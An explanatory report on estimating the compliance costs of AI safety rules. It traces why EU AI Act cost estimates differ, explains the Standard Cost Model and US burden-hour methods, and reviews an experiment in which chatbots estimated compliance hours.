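# Measuring the compliance cost of AI safety rules, and how the estimates affect what the rules require

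## What counts as the cost of an AI safety rule?

The compliance cost of a rule is everything a firm spends to obey it, from redesigning a product to filing a report. Governments usually estimate that cost before they adopt a rule, and lawmakers and industry groups cite the estimate when they argue for narrower duties or later deadlines. Estimates for rules on artificial intelligence (AI) differ greatly. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years, or about €6 billion a year. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, estimated a maximum of €100 million to €500 million for 2025, plus around €100 million for checks by outside assessors.

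Both figures are based on one study, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies for the Commission. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), members of the study team objected that Mueller had applied a cost meant for a small class of systems to all AI spending, and had ignored what firms already do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count.

### The kinds of cost

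The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-screening software among the "high-risk" uses, to which the Act's main requirements apply. A firm that sells such software has to write technical documentation, keep records and draft instructions for the employers who buy it. Its administrative burden is what it spends on producing and supplying this information, minus what it would have spent anyway.

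The firm may also have to spend money on the system itself, by cleaning its training data, measuring whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men, and retraining it if so. This is substantive compliance cost, which the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the handbook for officials who prepare EU legislation, calls "adjustment costs". The term "compliance costs" can mislead because its meaning varies. In 2021 the Commission used it for the substantive part alone and listed administrative burden separately, whereas the 2025 handbook uses it for adjustment, paperwork and regulatory charges together. The wider sense is more useful because the firm has to pay all three.

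The cost of redesign is probably the hardest to forecast, because it depends on what the tests find. The European Commission gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable if its maker ignores the requirements, and unprofitable if the maker has to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission reasoned that the right to non-discrimination outweighs the lost business in that case. But officials based their cost figures on the hours of work that an average system needs, so the figures are a poor guide for a firm whose tests find a problem.

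Some rules also require a firm to pay an outside assessor. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, but a provider of CV-screening software may do this itself and so pays no fee. Makers of some other systems, such as AI safety components in certain regulated products, need an outside body. The Commission expected that body to charge €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing the maker's procedures, and €3,000 to €7,500 for reviewing each product's documentation. It compared these fees with about €25,000 for the conformity assessment of a laptop and an average of €275,000 under the EU's machinery rules. These figures cover different kinds of work, and the AI fee is low partly because the Commission assumed a review of the maker's documents lasting one to two and a half days.

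Delay also costs money, since a product waiting for a certificate or for guidance earns nothing in the meantime. The European Commission classes waiting time as a "hassle cost" and concedes that most of its assessments leave out hassle costs because the category is poorly defined. Under the AI Act, firms are presumed to comply if they follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write for a law. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one finished standard for high-risk systems. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lawmakers acknowledged that late standards and late national preparations had made the burden heavier than expected.

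Buyers and taxpayers also bear some of the cost. Employers who buy the screening software must have someone oversee it, which the European Commission estimated would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one employee's time. Over five years, that is more than the seller's one-off cost in the same estimate, but the Commission left it out of its EU-wide totals because it falls on users. Taxpayers pay for the regulator. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the Act, depending on what it already had in place, with ten more at EU level.

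### Business as usual

A rule costs a firm only what the firm would not have spent without it. Estimators therefore subtract the business-as-usual cost, which is what the firm would have spent on a required activity anyway. How much they subtract can matter more than any other choice they make, as the Commission's 2021 figures for a single average system show. The Commission assumed that such a system costs €170,000 to develop.

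| Requirement | Estimated cost | Part of the headline figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because competent firms already do this |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |

The three items in the headline add up to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000. It then judged that by 2025 firms would be doing about a third of this work for their own reasons, and so arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It excluded the largest item, checking that the system is accurate and robust, reasoning that any supplier has to make sure its product works. That is plausible for accuracy in general, but less obviously true of narrower questions that customers may never ask about, such as whether a CV screener is equally accurate for men and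 women.

The estimated cost also depends on the baseline. The Commission compared the Act with a Europe that had no national AI laws, though it noted that member states would probably have passed their own, at similar or higher cost to firms that sell across borders.

The sharpest dispute over business as usual concerned the quality management system, the set of documented procedures a firm uses to keep its products in line with requirements. CEPS's study put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller counted this cost, but according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already have such procedures and that including them would be "misleading". The reply is convincing for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a small firm selling CV-screening software,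 which probably didn't have to set up a quality management system under any product law before the AI Act. For that firm, the estimate is a few thousand euros if the system counts as business as usual and a few hundred thousand if it doesn't. CEPS accepted that these sums are significant for small companies, but stressed that a firm bears them in full only if it starts from nothing.

### Documents and tests

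The table includes both documentation and testing duties. A documentation duty requires a firm to write, keep, publish or file information. A testing duty requires a firm to find out, by experiment, measurement or independent examination, whether a system is safe or works as its maker claims. The duty to supply instructions to employers is a documentation duty. The duty to ensure accuracy is mostly a testing duty, since a firm cannot know how accurate its system is without measuring it.

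Many duties mix the two. A rule may tell the CV-screening firm to assess the risk of discrimination. One firm could comply by having a lawyer fill in a form saying that the risk is moderate and that the engineers reviewed the training data. Another could run thousands of pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's name, through the system and compare how often each version reaches the shortlist. Both firms would have a risk assessment, but only the second would have learned how its product behaves. Unless the rule specifies the method, whoever estimates its cost has to guess which firm is typical, and the estimate will depend largely on that guess.

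A rule can also require documentation about testing without requiring any testing. California's law on frontier models requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Conversely, an outside assessor may review only the maker's documentation and never run the system.

### Who produces the official figures

The European Commission writes an impact assessment and publishes it with its legislative proposal. Its guidance calls for one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which the Commission describes as an independent body within the Commission, reviews every draft assessment.

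An assessment made at that stage estimates the cost of the proposal, which the Council and the European Parliament can change a great deal before it becomes law. They added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the AI Act, so the 2021 figures do not cover it. Later changes do not always get an assessment either. The Commission did not prepare a separate one for the 2026 amendments, arguing that the changes were technical, and some stakeholders disputed this.

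Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people or firms must estimate the burden in hours and money, invite public comment and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The agency may leave out "usual and customary" work, the American version of business as usual. The Act covers only information. The cost of redesigning a product to comply with a federal rule belongs in the separate economic analysis that agencies prepare for significant rules.

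California has a broader procedure for its own agencies. When an agency expects a regulation to have an economic impact of more than $50 million in a twelve-month period, it must prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, covering benefits as well as costs, and submit it to the state's Department of Finance for comment. Neither this requirement nor the Paperwork Reduction Act applies when a state legislature passes a statute, as happened with all three American laws on frontier models.

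### The rules and their dates

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. It bans some practices outright, sets requirements for high-risk systems and adds separate duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments made in 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CV-screening software on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless it is meant for public authorities or its design changes significantly after that date.

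The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. They cover businesses that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. From January 2027 these businesses must notify the people concerned and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The businesses must also assess the risks to privacy, and have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the regulations. In the running example these duties fall mainly on the employer that uses the screening software.

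The other three laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its other requirements include protections for whistleblowers and reports of safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident.

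Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, it is the only one of the three laws that requires evaluation by an outside party; SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave that choice to the developer. Its annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

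## How is the burden of a rule calculated?

Most official European estimates of paperwork costs come from the Standard Cost Model. Officials multiply the hours a duty takes by the hourly cost of the person doing the work and by the number of firms that must do it. The method originated in the Netherlands in the early 2000s. Other EU and OECD countries soon took it up, and developing countries have since adapted it, according to a Government of Kosovo handbook (2024) that applies the model to the country's own proposed laws. In October 2005 the European Commission proposed a common version for EU legislation, based on the variants that many member states already had (European Commission, *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'*, 2009).

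### The calculation step by step

An official who follows the European Commission's 2025 handbook first lists every duty to produce or supply information that the proposal would impose. For the firm selling CV-screening software, these duties would include writing technical documentation and entering the product in a public database. The official then divides each duty into activities, such as reading the requirement, training staff, retrieving data, meeting a lawyer, filling in the form and sending it.

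The price of each activity is the time it takes multiplied by the hourly cost of the person doing it. The time should be what a "normally efficient" firm needs, so the official discards firms whose hours are clearly out of line and takes an average or median of the rest. The hourly cost is gross pay plus, by default, 25% for overheads such as premises and IT. If small firms usually hire an accountant for the job, the official uses the accountant's fee instead.

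The official multiplies this price by the number of firms and by the number of times a year they must act, assuming that every firm obeys the rule. The last step is to subtract the business-as-usual cost:

administrative burden = (hours × hourly cost × firms × times per year) − business-as-usual cost

If the proposal also abolishes older duties, the official prices those in the same way and subtracts them too.

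The handbook gives an example of a yearly form for which an engineer spends 25 hours gathering information and a clerk spends five hours filling it in. If the engineer costs €50 an hour and the clerk €30, overheads included, the form costs each firm €1,400 a year, or €140 million in total if 100,000 firms must file it. But if national law already requires most of the same information, so that firms would do 60% of the work anyway, the administrative burden of the EU rule is only €56 million.

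The inputs are often rough. The handbook allows officials to use available EU statistics in standard cases and reserves surveys and field work for exceptional ones. Assuming that every firm obeys every rule probably makes the result too high. Assuming that firms are "normally efficient" may make it too low, since a firm is unlikely to be efficient at something it is doing for the first time. The handbook describes the Commission's cost figures as simplifications "meant to convey magnitudes".

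### Targets for cutting the total

Once every information duty has a cost in euros, a government can add up the costs and promise to cut the total. The EU did this in 2007. The European Commission set out the plan in its *Action Programme for Reducing Administrative Burdens in the European Union* (2007), and in March of that year the European Council, which brings together the heads of national governments, endorsed a 25% cut by 2012. According to the Commission's *Action Programme for Reducing Administrative Burdens in the EU* (2009), the target covered EU legislation and the national measures that implement it, and the leaders invited member states to set "national targets of comparable ambition".

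The Commission maintained that the programme was "not about deregulation", according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Better law-making 2005*. Torriti argued in *Standard cost model* that building the method into EU impact assessments might still tilt policy towards deregulation.

The current targets are a 25% cut for all firms and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. In 2023 the Commission applied the 25% target only to reporting duties. In 2025 it extended both targets to all recurring administrative costs, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put at €150 billion for 2022. The Commission hopes to cut a quarter of that, €37.5 billion a year, by the end of its mandate in 2029.

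The €150 billion is an approximation. Eurostat updated an expert group's 2012 estimate using trends from the member states that had data, according to a note in the European Commission's *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025). On its simplification page, the Commission reports net savings of more than €22 billion a year from initiatives between January 2025 and July 2026. That total appears to include proposals that Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted.

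### An example: registering an exempted AI system

One of the smallest items in this programme shows how officials apply the model to AI. An AI system in one of the AI Act's listed uses can be exempt from the high-risk requirements if, for instance, it only does a preparatory task. A tool that sorts incoming CVs by job opening, without judging them, might qualify. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider still had to register such a system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty, and its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated what firms would save.

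Officials allowed 2.5 hours for reading the requirements, registering the provider and uploading the information, most of which the provider already has. The average labour cost in information services was €37.19 an hour in 2020, which they rounded up to €40. The cost per firm is therefore €100.

To count the firms, they began with the 1.65 million enterprises in the EU that have ten or more employees, of which 13.5% use AI. They then narrowed the number down in four steps:

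- 1.65 million × 13.5% = 222,750 firms using AI
- a third of these also develop AI = 74,250
- 10% of these have a high-risk system = 7,425
- 20% of these could claim the exemption = 1,485

At €100 each, 1,485 firms would save €148,500 a year. This is about 0.05% of €297 million, the Commission's lowest estimate of the total savings from its AI amendments.

The share of firms using AI comes from a Eurostat survey, but the other shares are assumptions. The Commission gave no source for the "third" that develop AI, chose 10% as the middle of a 5% to 15% range, and described 20% as the most that could be exempt. Because the formula only multiplies, the total changes in proportion to each assumption.

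| Guess | Commission's value | Alternative | Firms | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 1,485 | €148,500 |
| AI users that also develop AI | a third | a tenth | 446 | €44,550 |
| AI users that also develop AI | a third | half | 2,228 | €222,750 |
| Developers with a high-risk system | 10% | 5% | 743 | €74,250 |
| Developers with a high-risk system | 10% | 15% | 2,228 | €222,750 |
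| Systems that could be exempt | 20% | 50% | 3,713 | €371,250 |
| Hours per firm | 2.5 | 10 | 1,485 | €594,000 |
| Hourly cost | €40 | €50 | 1,485 | €185,625 |
| Firms using AI | 13.5% | 75% | 8,250 | €825,000 |

The 75% in the last row is the EU's target for AI use in 2030, which the Commission applied to another saving in the same document. The alternatives of 5% and 15% are the ends of the Commission's own range, and the others are illustrations. The €50 rate adds the handbook's 25% for overheads to the Commission's €40. Changing only the shares of developers and high-risk systems to their low alternatives lowers the total to about €22,000. The total rises to about €4.2 million, nearly 190 times as much, if half of AI users are developers, 15% of those have a high-risk system, half of the systems are exempt and each firm needs ten hours at €50.

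The count also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, although these make up 94% of the EU's 26.1 million small and medium-sized enterprises and include many AI start-ups. If such firms had exempted systems as often as larger ones do, they would add about 22,000 registrations and bring the total to roughly €2.4 million. That is probably too high, because very small firms are less likely to use AI, but even a fraction of it would exceed the Commission's figure. Presenting the saving as yearly has the opposite effect and makes the Commission's estimate too high, because its 2.5 hours include a one-off registration of the provider. A firm with one product that rarely changes would save the €100 about once.

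The estimate is very uncertain, but the cost is small on any plausible assumption. Even in the most expensive case above, a firm would spend €500. A better estimate would hardly help decide whether the duty is worthwhile, since that depends mostly on how useful the register is.

### Burden hours in the United States

American agencies use much the same calculation under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but their main unit is the hour. They multiply the hours per response by the number of responses a year and the number of respondents, then usually convert the total into dollars.

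The Commerce Department did this for a rule on advanced AI that it proposed under President Biden's 2023 executive order. Companies with AI models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds would have had to report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 each. That is about 83 hours for each quarterly report, or two weeks' work for one person. If only five companies had to report, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

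The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all objected in the official comments that the figure was far too low, according to Rinehart, who quotes no alternative count of hours from them. Rinehart does quote a figure from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan told a trade publication that a company could spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

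That would be $1,700 to $2,450 an hour for 333 hours of work. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's officials used for lawyers, the same amount would pay for between 5,700 and 8,100 hours, more than the bureau expected from all companies together. Wan may have had a broader set of tasks in mind, and a payments company has no obvious experience of reporting on frontier models. The objections show that the companies concerned expected a higher cost, but not how much higher.

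There is independent evidence that burden estimates in general are unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them. According to Rinehart's summary, 76 did not convert the hours into dollars, and neither does the Commerce Department's estimate. One agency had understated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated one by more than 12 million hours. The agencies' internal checks missed these errors. Agencies often relied on the judgement of programme staff and had little means of checking an estimate once firms were filling in the forms. The GAO's examples include errors in both directions, so they don't support the claim that agencies always guess too low.

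### Surveys and payrolls

A government can also ask firms how much time they spend on regulation, instead of building up an estimate from activities. The British government did this for its target of cutting the burden by 25% by the end of the current Parliament. HM Treasury's *Technical Annex* (2025) uses a regular survey in which businesses report how many days a month their staff spend "dealing with all regulation". Officials multiplied the average by typical pay and by the number of businesses with employees, which gave £19.0 billion a year. They also took the total from a detailed exercise that ended in 2010 and adjusted it for inflation and for the trend in the survey, which gave £25.9 billion. They used the midpoint, £22.4 billion, as the baseline, so the target is a cut of £5.6 billion.

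This method was much cheaper than measuring every duty again, which the UK's National Audit Office had warned would be expensive and difficult. The respondents deal with the rules themselves, but their answers are less precise than they look. A manager who reports three days a month may include work that the firm would do anyway, and may count a safety inspection as well as the form that follows it. Officials extended the trend line back to 2010, but it is based on five surveys, all from 2016 or later. Legislators also cannot use a survey about all regulation to estimate what one new rule would add.

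Surveys about a single law are possible, but the respondents may not be typical. When the Commission asked firms that had joined its voluntary AI Pact about the cost of the AI Act, nearly half of those answering had more than 750 employees.

Economists have also used payroll data. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic combined records of the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks those occupations involve. They used these to estimate how much of a firm's wage bill pays for complying with government rules, and found an average of 1.34% for 2002 to 2014. The share was highest in workplaces with around 500 employees, which suggests that small firms do not always bear the heaviest burden for their size.

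This approach does not depend on anyone's memory or on a regulator's guess about hours, and a company has little opportunity to exaggerate. But it covers only the firm's own staff, so it leaves out equipment and outside consultants. It also requires data from firms that are already complying, and, like the British survey, it gives a total for all rules together. So an official estimating the cost of an AI law that nobody has yet had to obey will probably fall back on the Standard Cost Model or something close to it.

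### Asking chatbots for the hours

In early 2025 Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers at a regulated company. They did this for the Commerce Department's rule and two parts of California's draft privacy regulations: risk assessments, and the duties on businesses that automate significant decisions. The table compares their first-year estimates with the official hours per company.

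| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden, but the results only partly support that. ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure, and its answers for the other two rules were mostly lower than the official ones. For the Commerce Department's rule, the highest answer was four times the lowest. The evidence is stronger for later years in California, where officials expected updating a risk assessment to take 18 to 36 hours a year and all three chatbots estimated at least 40.

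Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' answers as a gut check. But nobody had yet measured how long compliance work takes, so there was nothing to compare the answers with. A more capable chatbot's answers couldn't be checked either, at least until firms have complied for a year or two and someone has counted their hours.

Rinehart also used California's official figures for hours to calculate costs over ten years. After discounting future costs by 2% a year, Rinehart valued the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion and the duties on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. These totals appear to contain an arithmetical error, because discounting should make a total smaller than the plain sum of the yearly costs.

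Rinehart quotes costs for risk assessments of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At the upper end of that range, the ten-year total is $207 million + 9 × $62 million, or about $0.8 billion. For automated decisions, the costs are $835 million in the first year and up to $250 million in each later year, for a ten-year total of up to about $3.1 billion.

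Rinehart's totals are about nine times too high. The multiple is close to 9.16, the factor that converts a constant yearly payment into its present value over ten years at 2%, so Rinehart seems to have added up all ten years of costs and then treated the sum as a yearly cost. Discounted once, California's figures give roughly $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for risk assessments and $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion for automated decisions.

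The same factor appears in Rinehart's more extreme scenarios. In one, all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law have to comply with the duties on automated decisions, and they pay contractors' market rates, up to $395 an hour for software engineers. Rinehart's total is $210 billion, but the yearly costs add up to about $23 billion.

The error also affects the dollar totals for the chatbots' answers, but not the hours. Rinehart wrote that Claude and Grok implied a cost for risk assessments ten times as high as California's. That comparison uses a chatbot total that covers all the businesses, while the official total is an average of scenarios in which a quarter, half or all of them are covered. When both totals cover every business, the chatbots' total is about six times as high.

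But some of Rinehart's criticisms of California's method are reasonable. The state's economists assumed that a firm's own staff would do the risk assessment at $56.40 an hour, the simple average of the pay of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer. At that rate, 120 hours cost $6,768. A small business that hires a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same hours.

### What the Standard Cost Model leaves out

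The Standard Cost Model is designed to measure only the cost of information duties, so it excludes adjustment costs such as retraining a biased CV screener. It also excludes most testing. When a business must have a product tested to get an authorisation or certificate, officials following the European Commission's handbook should not treat the cost of the test as administrative. For safety plans, they should count the time spent collecting information about risks and filing the plan, but not the evacuation exercises.

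The boundary is less clear when a firm must assess its own product and report the result, because the handbook's general definition of administrative costs includes "assessments needed to generate the information". If an AI rule requires a firm to check its CV screener for bias, an official could treat the check as part of the reporting or as a product test. For a firm that runs thousands of paired CVs through its system, that choice may determine whether most of the cost counts as administrative.

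In its handbook, the Commission tells officials to estimate adjustment costs separately, as far as this is "feasible and proportionate". The EU's burden-reduction targets apply only to administrative costs. For other compliance costs, the Commission promises "meaningful reductions" but sets no figure.

The formula also leaves out delay, because it counts only hours of work. Governments sometimes include it anyway. HM Treasury counts faster approval of large infrastructure projects towards its 25% target, and values each month of delay to such a project at up to £1.5 million. A British estimate of administrative savings can therefore include the cost of delay, which an EU estimate of administrative burden would normally omit.

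The formula also has no term for benefits. Officials can subtract the cost of duties that a proposal abolishes, but they have to assess the harm it prevents elsewhere in the impact assessment, if they can measure it at all. For the AI amendments, the Commission discussed effects on safety and fundamental rights in a separate section and put no monetary value on them. For the registration duty, officials therefore had a cost for 2.5 hours of data entry but no monetary value for a regulator's ability to see which firms had declared their own systems exempt.

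## Why do estimates for the EU AI Act differ so much?

Mueller's estimate of €31 billion and the Commission's estimate of €100 million to €500 million both come from the study by CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, but Mueller and the Commission took different numbers from it. Because the estimates share a source, we can trace the gap step by step to the assumptions that cause it.

### What one system costs

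Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the German government's version of the Standard Cost Model, which includes tables of standard times for each kind of office task at three levels of difficulty. They listed what a firm would have to do to meet each of five planned requirements, looked up the times and multiplied them by €32 an hour, the EU average in information and communication. They then added purchases and part of specialists' salaries. The hours in the table are rounded.

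| Requirement | Hours | Labour | Specialists and purchases | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 86 | €2,763 | none priced | €2,763 | 9% |
| Documentation | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none priced | €3,627 | 12% |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 | 27% |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 | 37% |
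| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 | 100% |

The team divided the total by the price of a typical custom-built system, which they set at €170,000 using price guides on the websites of software and marketing firms. This gave the 17% overhead that Mueller later quoted.

The percentage depends heavily on the assumed pay. Industry experts told the team that €32 was too low, and doubling all the salaries would raise the overhead to 31%. The team also left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, which it found ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour. Twenty hours of advice would add €5,000 to €32,000, so these fees alone could double the cost of a system.

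The team assumed that compliance cost rises in proportion to a system's price, so compliance would cost about €2,900 for a €17,000 system and about €290,000 for a €1.7 million system. This assumption makes it easy to total costs across the market, but it is probably wrong for cheap systems, because reading the rules takes about as long for them as for expensive ones.

It is also unclear how often a firm pays. Renda and colleagues called the €29,277 an annual cost, but their totals count each system once, in the year a customer paid for it. The Commission treated the provider's part as a fixed cost of developing a system. If the specialists' salaries (€12,800 of the €29,277) recur for as long as the system is in use, the totals are too low.

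### Tests and documents in the total

Testing makes up about 40% of the €29,277. Most of this testing falls under robustness and accuracy, where it includes measuring accuracy on outside data, attacking the system with inputs designed to fool it, and running controlled trials in real conditions. The data requirement also includes 28 hours of testing, worth about €900. Documentation and information for users make up 27% of the total, and human oversight, mostly for a data scientist's time, makes up another 27%. The remaining 6% is for collecting, checking and cleaning data.

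The Commission's headline figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system leaves out robustness, accuracy and human oversight. Documentation and information make up 74% of what remains, and testing falls to 8%. The Commission reported the €10,733 separately, as an additional cost for firms that do not follow good practice. But anyone who looked only at the headline figure would think the Act mostly requires paperwork, although testing was the largest cost in the study.

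Estimates for the cost of outside checks also differ because they cover different work. Renda and colleagues priced an examination in which an independent body spends 16 hours reading the maker's documents, 14 hours auditing data and records, and 19 hours testing the system. The body would charge €18,200, and the maker's own preparation would bring the total to €23,000. The Commission's estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 covers only the review of documents. That may be closer to what assessors would do, because experts told Renda's team that these bodies seldom or never test medical software, since they lack the expertise and fear legal liability if they miss a defect.

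Testing is also the cost the team knew least about. They found testing costs from €100 to €1 million under earlier EU product laws, and used €10,000 for one comparison. Experts at their workshop did not accept this figure and suggested that the real cost might be higher, since the industry had no common procedures for testing AI. For security, the team included only €5,000 in total, although they noted costs of €5,000 to €10,000 for a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, and about €5,000 for an outside security team. They also expected that tests might lead to retraining or redesign, but did not estimate the cost of either.

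No one can estimate the cost of a requirement that no firm can meet. The Commission's draft called for training data free of errors, and Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, called the demand for unbiased data "completely implausible". Meeri Haataja, who runs a Finnish AI company, and Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, supported the Act. They objected to this requirement's feasibility rather than its cost, and preferred that firms document their due diligence and make a proportionate effort.

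### From one system to a whole market

Nobody knew how many AI systems European firms would sell, so Renda and colleagues estimated the number of "AI units" by dividing forecast spending on AI by €170,000. They then multiplied that number by the compliance cost per unit. A forecast of €66.3 billion in EU spending in 2025 gives about 390,000 units, and making all of them comply would cost €11.4 billion. A second forecast, made before the pandemic, put spending at €31.7 billion, which gives a cost of €5.5 billion, so the choice of market forecast alone roughly doubles the estimate.

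The division is valid only if customers pay just enough to cover development, an assumption the team stated explicitly. This is often untrue of software. If a firm spends €170,000 developing a CV screener and sells €1.7 million worth of licences, the formula counts ten units and ten sets of compliance costs, although the firm has only one product to test and document. This would make the total too high for products with many customers.

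In *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), a study of small firms, the consultancy Intellera first applied the Standard Cost Model as the Commission had, then repeated the calculation using the value of research and development instead of the value of the AI market. Development spending is a more sensible base because the cost arises mainly when a firm builds a product. A third scenario replaced the model with another approach, and a variant of it accounted for help from European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly supported centres that advise firms.

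### Where the €31 billion comes from

The study's totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, assuming the market grows fast, every AI system is high-risk and firms do none of the required work already. This is almost certainly the source of the total in Mueller's 2021 *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF.

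Renda and colleagues assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. A tenth of €31.3 billion is €3.1 billion, and the Commission's upper bound of €500 million a year comes to €2.5 billion over five years. Most of the difference therefore comes from the assumed share of systems that the main requirements cover.

The match is less close than it looks, because the Commission's €500 million was for 2025, the most expensive of the five years, and the Commission assumed that up to 15% of systems were high-risk. Comparing the estimates for 2025 alone, with the same forecast and the same 10% share, shows the other steps more clearly.

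| Step | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, all five requirements | €11.4 billion |
| Only the 10% assumed to be high-risk | €1.14 billion |
| Less 36% for business as usual and learning | €726 million |
| The Commission's rate of 4–5% of spending, instead of 11% | about €300 million |

Applying the high-risk share reduces the cost by a factor of ten, and the remaining steps reduce it by a factor of nearly four. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, pointed out that the Commission's own assessment left out some cost categories that were in the study the Commission had paid for, and that Mueller had missed this difference. CEPS also complained that Mueller cited the study as the Commission's own assessment.

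Renda and colleagues estimated a total of €1.45 billion, more than twice the Commission's highest combined figure of €600 million. Their total included €727 million for outside examinations in 2025, because they assumed every high-risk system would need one. The Commission's proposal let most providers check themselves, so the Commission allowed only about €100 million for verification.

### How many systems are high-risk?

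Mueller defended the larger number in an exchange with the Commission that Tech Monitor reported. Mueller argued that the 10% was arbitrary, that the sectors in which the Act lists high-risk uses account for up to 35% of the European economy, and that regulators could extend the list later. But 35% of €31.3 billion is about €11 billion, so the argument doesn't support the headline figure even if one accepts it.

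The 35% is also too high as an estimate of the share of AI systems that are high-risk, because the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. CEPS replied that in education, a system is high-risk if it assesses students or helps decide who is admitted. A university that uses AI to schedule lecture rooms would be in one of Mueller's sectors, but it would not have to meet the main requirements for that system.

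But Mueller was right that the lower share had little evidence behind it. Renda and colleagues wrote that the true proportion was unknown. The Commission estimated 5% to 15% because it expected high-risk uses to be exceptional, and it did so before legislators had settled the list of those uses. Each percentage point adds about €310 million to the five-year total, before any deduction for work that firms already do. Some small firms also told Renda's team that they might avoid regulated products. That would lower the measured cost of compliance, but customers would lose the products that went unbuilt.

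Mueller's press release also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. If compliance adds 17% to the price of every system, a firm with a fixed budget can buy about 15% less AI. If the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and these make up a tenth of the firm's spending, it can buy about 1.5% less. Investors might react more strongly than a fixed budget implies, but the 17% figure isn't evidence that they would.

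### How much would firms do anyway?

Renda and colleagues based the study's 36% deduction on a ranking of sectors by how intensively they use data. They assumed that information technology firms, at the top, would already meet half of the requirements, and that other sectors would meet less in proportion to their ranking. A transport firm would save under 6%. Across the economy, the deduction was only 9%.

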